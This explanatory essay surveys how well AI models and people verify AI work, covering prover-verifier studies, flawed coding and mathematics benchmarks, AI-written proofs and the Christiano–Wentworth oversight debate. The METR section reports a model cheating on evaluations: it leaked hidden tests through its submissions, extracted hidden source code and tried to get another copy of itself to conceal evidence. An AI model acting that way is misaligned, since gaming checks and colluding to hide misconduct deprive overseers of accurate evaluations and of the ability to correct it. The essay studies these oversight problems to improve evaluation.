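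A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where checking improved steadily with a model's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which models accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on very easy problems, very hard problems or answers from a strong prover. Neither verifier helped much in those cases.

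This is evidence that developers can't always close the prover-verifier gap by using a larger model as the verifier. But GPT-4o was the strongest verifier in the study, and much more capable models have appeared since. The study doesn't show what a verifier far stronger than its prover could do on the same problems.

Another option is to use a weaker prover. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. A developer might accept that loss in return for errors that the verifier can detect, but a weak prover can't help with problems it never solves.

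### Checking across model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, having models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Self-verification produced the smallest gains, and verification across families produced the largest. The models that were best at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers when those answers were their own.

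Similarity between prover and verifier helps explain this. Using a program to compare the content of models' solutions, the researchers found that the verifier accepted more wrong answers when the prover's solutions more closely resembled those the verifier would have written. This fits the evidence that models share many errors, and it supports independent checking as a way out of the regress. A developer can get a stronger verifier by choosing a model less similar to the prover, even if that model is no more capable.

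Lu and colleagues also examined reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96 per cent of solutions from Qwen3 and 73 per cent of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1 or 2 per cent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The two newer families gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-verification, while the older ones gained a little.

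The researchers suggest that the newer models had already done the useful checking while solving the problem. If so, their first answers already include the benefit, and a small gain doesn't mean that these models are bad at finding their own mistakes. But phrases like "let me check" don't prove that a model checked anything, and the other results suggest a less favourable explanation. In the Qwen families, the later training that taught models to reason made them better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but also more likely to accept their own remaining errors.

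Lu and colleagues count Huang's paper among the sceptical work on self-improvement, along with *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), which deals with reasoning and planning. The 2023 experiments apply differently to newer models because reasoning models now do some of the reviewing that Huang and colleagues had to request, and do it before answering. But having the same model approve its finished answer still adds little, so developers who want more assurance should look for a different source of evidence.

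### Where checking helps and where it vanishes

Complexity theory is an unreliable guide to which answers a model can check, because a model may be unable to carry out a check even when an easy one exists. Checking a completed sudoku requires only looking for repeated numbers, while solving large puzzles is thought to take exponentially more work. Song and colleagues tested models on small 4 × 4 puzzles. The Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8 per cent of them. Checking its own answers raised this by 17 percentage points, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from checking theirs.

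Lu and colleagues found higher gains from verification on sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that depend on knowledge. They also report lower gains for matrix multiplication, and say there is no shortcut for checking a product. But Freivalds' test is one, so the gains may be lower only because the models didn't use it. In that case, a better procedure could make the same models stronger verifiers.

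The GV-gap was close to zero on trivia questions. The four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5 and 41.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and filtering their own answers changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model may catch an arithmetic mistake by redoing the sum, but if it recalls a name wrongly, it will rely on the same memory to check it.

This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models often verify facts more reliably than they produce them. The researchers taught eight models invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise correct statements before they could answer the corresponding questions. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise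 them.

A similar difference appeared in commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the incorrect ones. If Alice proposes the correct score and Bob a wrong one, and the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts Alice's and rejects Bob's 70 per cent of the time, and does the reverse 2.4 per cent of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or rejects both.

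In this example, someone else has supplied the correct answer, whereas the GV-gap depends on how well the model tells its own right answers from its wrong ones. If GPT 5.4 also rejected 88 per cent of its own wrong scores, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50 to about 87 per cent. But its own wrong scores will probably be more familiar to it than someone else's, so it may accept far more of them. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this kind of filtering.

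They did find two reasons to be careful about using models as fact-checkers. When they taught a model a new answer to an old question, it began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Commercial models had a milder form of this problem with the weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in question in a neighbouring week than to reject another song from the top ten. Longer reasoning didn't meaningfully improve the models' overall accuracy in either producing or verifying facts, and it made OpenAI's models more willing to accept both true and false statements.

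To check facts, a stronger verifier needs more knowledge, such as access to a reliable record, because more computation can't recover a score the model never learned.

### Judging items and writing the standard

All these experiments supply a standard for what counts as right. Developers increasingly have models write the standard too, for example as an answer key or a set of tests. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judge single items with how well they write out a whole standard.

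In the simplest experiment, a model received 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when a model includes words that don't belong or leaves out words that do. If five words fit and a model lists four, three of them correctly, its F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67.

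| Size of Qwen2.5 model (parameters) | F1 when listing the words | F1 when judging one word at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 7 billion | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.77 |

When asked for a short program that tests whether a word fits the rule, the three smaller models wrote programs that scored between 0.98 and 1.00. So the models had trouble producing the complete list in one pass, not with the rule itself.

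The same difference appeared in a task closer to real use. Models wrote tests for 164 programming problems from short descriptions. The researchers ran these tests on 1,560 programs that had passed a demanding set of reference tests and 904 that had failed it. The largest Qwen2.5 model's tests rejected 97 per cent of the wrong programs but accepted only 42 per cent of the correct ones. When the same model judged the programs directly, its F1 score was 0.90.

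These tests seem to work very well as a filter. About 63 per cent of all the programs were correct, compared with about 96 per cent of those that passed, a verifier gain of more than 30 points. This measure ignores the correct programs that the tests rejected. A developer who needs one working program can keep generating programs until one passes, but a developer who uses the tests for training would penalise the model for most of its correct programs. Training a model with machine-written answer keys for the word lists lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points compared with using a complete key.

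A reviewer may not notice what is missing from a standard. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys for the word lists and had models look for them. Adjusted for false alarms, their detection rate was 30 per cent for wrongly included words and 9 per cent for omissions. A reviewer can check each listed word separately, but has to think of a missing word to notice that it isn't there.

Reasoning helped with some of these tasks. It raised GPT-5.1's score for listing words from 0.67 to 0.98, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.88 to 0.96. In a smaller experiment with 80 programming problems, reasoning raised the score of Opus's tests from 0.65 to 0.86, still below the 0.96 Opus reached by judging programs directly, and didn't improve GPT-5.1's tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning works well when a model can apply a short rule to each candidate in turn, and less reliably when it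 has to work out from a description what a program should do.

Many of the faulty tests simply expected a wrong output. In one set written by a model with 14 billion parameters, 70 per cent of the test suites ran properly but contained at least one such error. Running the tests on a program known to be correct exposes these errors. Keeping only the suites that accepted such a program cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–95 per cent to at most about 5 per cent across the seven models compared, but it also discarded most of the suites. Replacing the wrong outputs with the correct program's outputs saved many of them. For one model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21 to 69 per cent.

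This remedy requires a correct program, which is often what the developer is trying to get. As Wei says, good tests make programs easy to check, but someone has to write them, and these models were much worse at writing tests than at judging.

### What known answers leave out

To measure how often a verifier errs, researchers need to know which answers are right, so most of these studies use mathematics, programs, puzzles and recorded facts. They provide good evidence on whether more computation, more knowledge or a better procedure can strengthen a verifier, but little on the kinds of checking that oversight will require. None of them tests whether a verifier can confirm that a long plan contains no hidden harm. The summaries that Saunders and colleagues used come closest to work without an answer key, but people could still compare each summary with a short text.

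Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the main disagreement between Christiano and Wentworth, which is whether overseers will notice dangerous work. Verifiers missed more errors as provers became stronger, as Wentworth would expect. Nobody had trained those provers to deceive a verifier, and a prover that chose its most convincing errors would probably escape detection even more often. But the verifiers worked without a critic to point out faults, and Christiano's argument depends on that kind of help.

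Developers also can't assume that error rates measured on questions with known answers will hold on other questions. Suppose a prover gets 30 per cent of examination questions right, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. About 66 per cent of the accepted answers are then right. On research questions, the prover might be right only 10 per cent of the time, and the verifier might still accept 90 per cent of right answers but also accept 60 per cent of wrong ones. Only about 14 per cent of the accepted answers would then be right, but a developer with no answer key would still expect 66 per cent.

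## Where checking has failed or lagged in practice

Even an answer key may be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Epoch AI audited three widely used tests of AI models and found faults in a large share of the problems. The tests cover programming and mathematics, where Jason Wei's "verifier's law" predicts fast progress because answers are supposed to be easy to check.

### Tests that reject correct programs

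SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a bug that was reported and fixed in an open-source project. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. The repaired code must pass all the hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

An overseer wants to know whether a repair does what the bug report asks, but a programmer wrote the hidden tests to check one particular repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4 per cent).

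In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. In one problem, a diagram-drawing tool had to take account of type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it uses. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the problem report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails before the tests check what it does. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. For example, a programmer fixed three faults in a mathematics library together, but the problem describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

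The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that o3 found hard. But 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the whole set, so a model that made every repair correctly but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84 per cent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 per cent, up only six points in six months.

Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got every frontier model it tested to reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Models that remember a solution can therefore pass flawed tests that reject other correct solutions.

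### Tests that check too little

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code judged 200 tasks broken, with a researcher making the final decision. In the other, software engineers judged 249 broken, with five engineers reviewing each task.

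The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1 per cent.

The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, got through weak tests or found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

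Auditors who start from failed attempts will more easily find tests that reject correct programs than tests that accept wrong ones, because a wrong program that passes looks like a success. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it gives no estimate of how many wrong programs pass the tests for the other 362 problems.

### Wrong answers in the key

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and earns a point if the answer is correct. Judging only the answer, and not the reasoning, is the simplest kind of checking, but it works only if the recorded answer is right. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

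When the recorded answer is wrong, a model gets no credit for solving the problem but does get credit for repeating the author's mistake. The damage grows as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 42 per cent of problems, and errors are equally common in easy and hard ones. A model that can solve 5 per cent of the problems then loses about two percentage points, while one that can solve 90 per cent loses about 38. The losses are smaller if some of the errors didn't change the answer. Because weak models lose so little, a faulty key can go unnoticed until models improve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after the correction, scores were higher for all models while their ranking stayed similar.

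Stronger models helped find the errors. In May, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores. A model that can solve a problem gives the reviewer a second answer to compare with the answer key. If the two differ, a mathematician can look for one specific mistake instead of rereading every problem. OpenAI also says that better models make flaws in evaluations easier to find.

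Christiano and Leike recommend this division of labour, and it worked here. It would have missed an error that both the models and the problem's author had made.

### A prover that attacks the scoring

In these audits, most of the damage came from careless tests, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble with a model that cheated. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When it tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same software.

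By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
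|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose, to simplify, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above 20 hours. Excluding the four cheating attempts gives three successes in six and a horizon of 20 hours, but that estimate rests on only six attempts. For several of METR's most informative long tasks, excluding cheating attempts left no data.

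None of the three rules measures how often the model could have done the work without cheating, which is what METR wanted to know. Counting cheating as failure underrates the model when it could have solved the task honestly, while undetected cheating counts as success and overrates it. Even the lowest estimate may therefore be too high, and METR doesn't consider any of the numbers robust. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied and which also depend on automatic checks.

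To score these tasks properly, METR had to establish that the model had not cheated anywhere in a long attempt, which is much harder than checking whether the final program passes its tests. METR was somewhat reassured because the model had misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report it. But METR warned that a later model showing much less misbehaviour may have learned to hide it. In some incidents that OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

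### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, which OpenAI selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

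Reviewers found mistakes quickly. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the true share of faulty manuscripts could be much higher because this figure includes only faults found within days.

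About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet done this. For the other results, specialists have to read the whole argument. The share with Lean proofs was still 42 per cent at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The article quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

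Some of the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar loss of clarity when they trained a model only to get right answers.

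Readers also don't know how many wrong proofs the model wrote along the way, which they would need to know to judge the unformalised proofs. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote plausible but wrong proofs for another 1,000. If OpenAI's selection kept 90 per cent of the right proofs and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, OpenAI would have published 270 right proofs and 50 wrong ones, so nearly one in six would be wrong. If the model had written only 100 plausible but wrong proofs, the same selection would have let through five. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help readers estimate the number of wrong proofs if it included the failed attempts.

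### Lean proofs that people still had to check

A Lean proof may not check the argument in the paper it accompanies, as an earlier case shows. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

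If Hansen is right, the result still holds, but the paper is no longer certified. A mathematician who studies it to learn why the result is true may be studying an argument that no one has checked.

Lean also can't check whether an idea is new, because that requires knowledge of the literature. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. The model had found them using roughly $2,000 worth of computation. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

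OpenAI handled its most ambitious claim differently. In October, it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying modern physics, is mathematically well founded. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. This protects readers from a wrong proof, much as Leike's rule of discarding unevaluated work would, but it also prevents other people who might find a mistake from checking it.

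The burden on reviewers extends beyond OpenAI's papers. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August. Reviewers can work faster when they concentrate on a few problems. For one test of AI-written proofs, specialists spent two days at Harvard grading them together. They still disagreed about some proofs, because a proof counted as correct if its flaws looked easy to repair, which is a matter of judgment.

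### Research results and code changes

Research outside mathematics usually can't be checked with a Lean proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' authors judged the agents' results and rejected both. Nobody has fully written down the standard for deciding whether research is sound and worth publishing, but these judges were unusually well prepared to apply it because they had already worked on the same questions. Most people who receive AI-written research won't have done the work themselves. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such research fails.

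The numbers from software are larger, but the evidence is less direct. He and colleagues (2026) found that people authored twice as many code changes, while the rates at which changes were merged (accepted into the shared program) and reverted (taken out again) stayed flat. If reviewers had started approving a lot of obviously broken code, the revert rate should have risen, so the result is evidence against a collapse in review.

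But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem. Suppose that 4 per cent of merged changes used to be faulty and people noticed and reverted half of those, giving a revert rate of 2 per cent. If 8 per cent are now faulty and people notice and revert only a quarter, the rate is still 2 per cent. The share of merged changes with unnoticed faults has risen from 2 to 6 per cent, and because the total number of changes has doubled, there are six times as many changes with unnoticed faults.

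People revert some correct changes and fix many faulty ones without reverting them. A company could use random audits or planted faults to find out whether its reviewers have kept up.

### Who found the errors, and when

Christiano's view explains much of what happened once someone had found a fault. It is easy to confirm that a test demands a function name the problem never mentions, or that a proof has a plus sign where it needs a minus. As he expected, AI assistance also made it practical to search hundreds of problems for such faults.

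Wentworth's view fits what happened before that. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 problems from which OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, in order to remove unfair tests. OpenAI published its audit of the remaining flaws a year and a half after releasing the set, and in the meantime developers across the industry used the scores to compare their models. The audit took teams of experienced engineers. It also took specialists to uncover the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof, which most people who read about the result could not have noticed.

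Finding a fault also didn't guarantee that anyone acted on it. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the benchmark a day after OpenAI recommended it. Someone in the discussion had audited the whole benchmark, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable and told the maintainers, who didn't reply. OpenAI kept its recommendation for about five months.

These cases include only the faults that people found, so they can't show how many remain. These faults also did little lasting harm, because Epoch AI could correct its scores and OpenAI could withdraw its papers.

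An evaluation error does more harm when someone acts on the result before it is corrected. OpenAI uses coding evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and tests that reject correct programs make a model look less capable than it is. If a company plans to add safeguards once a score passes a threshold, such tests can delay the safeguards until after the model is in use.
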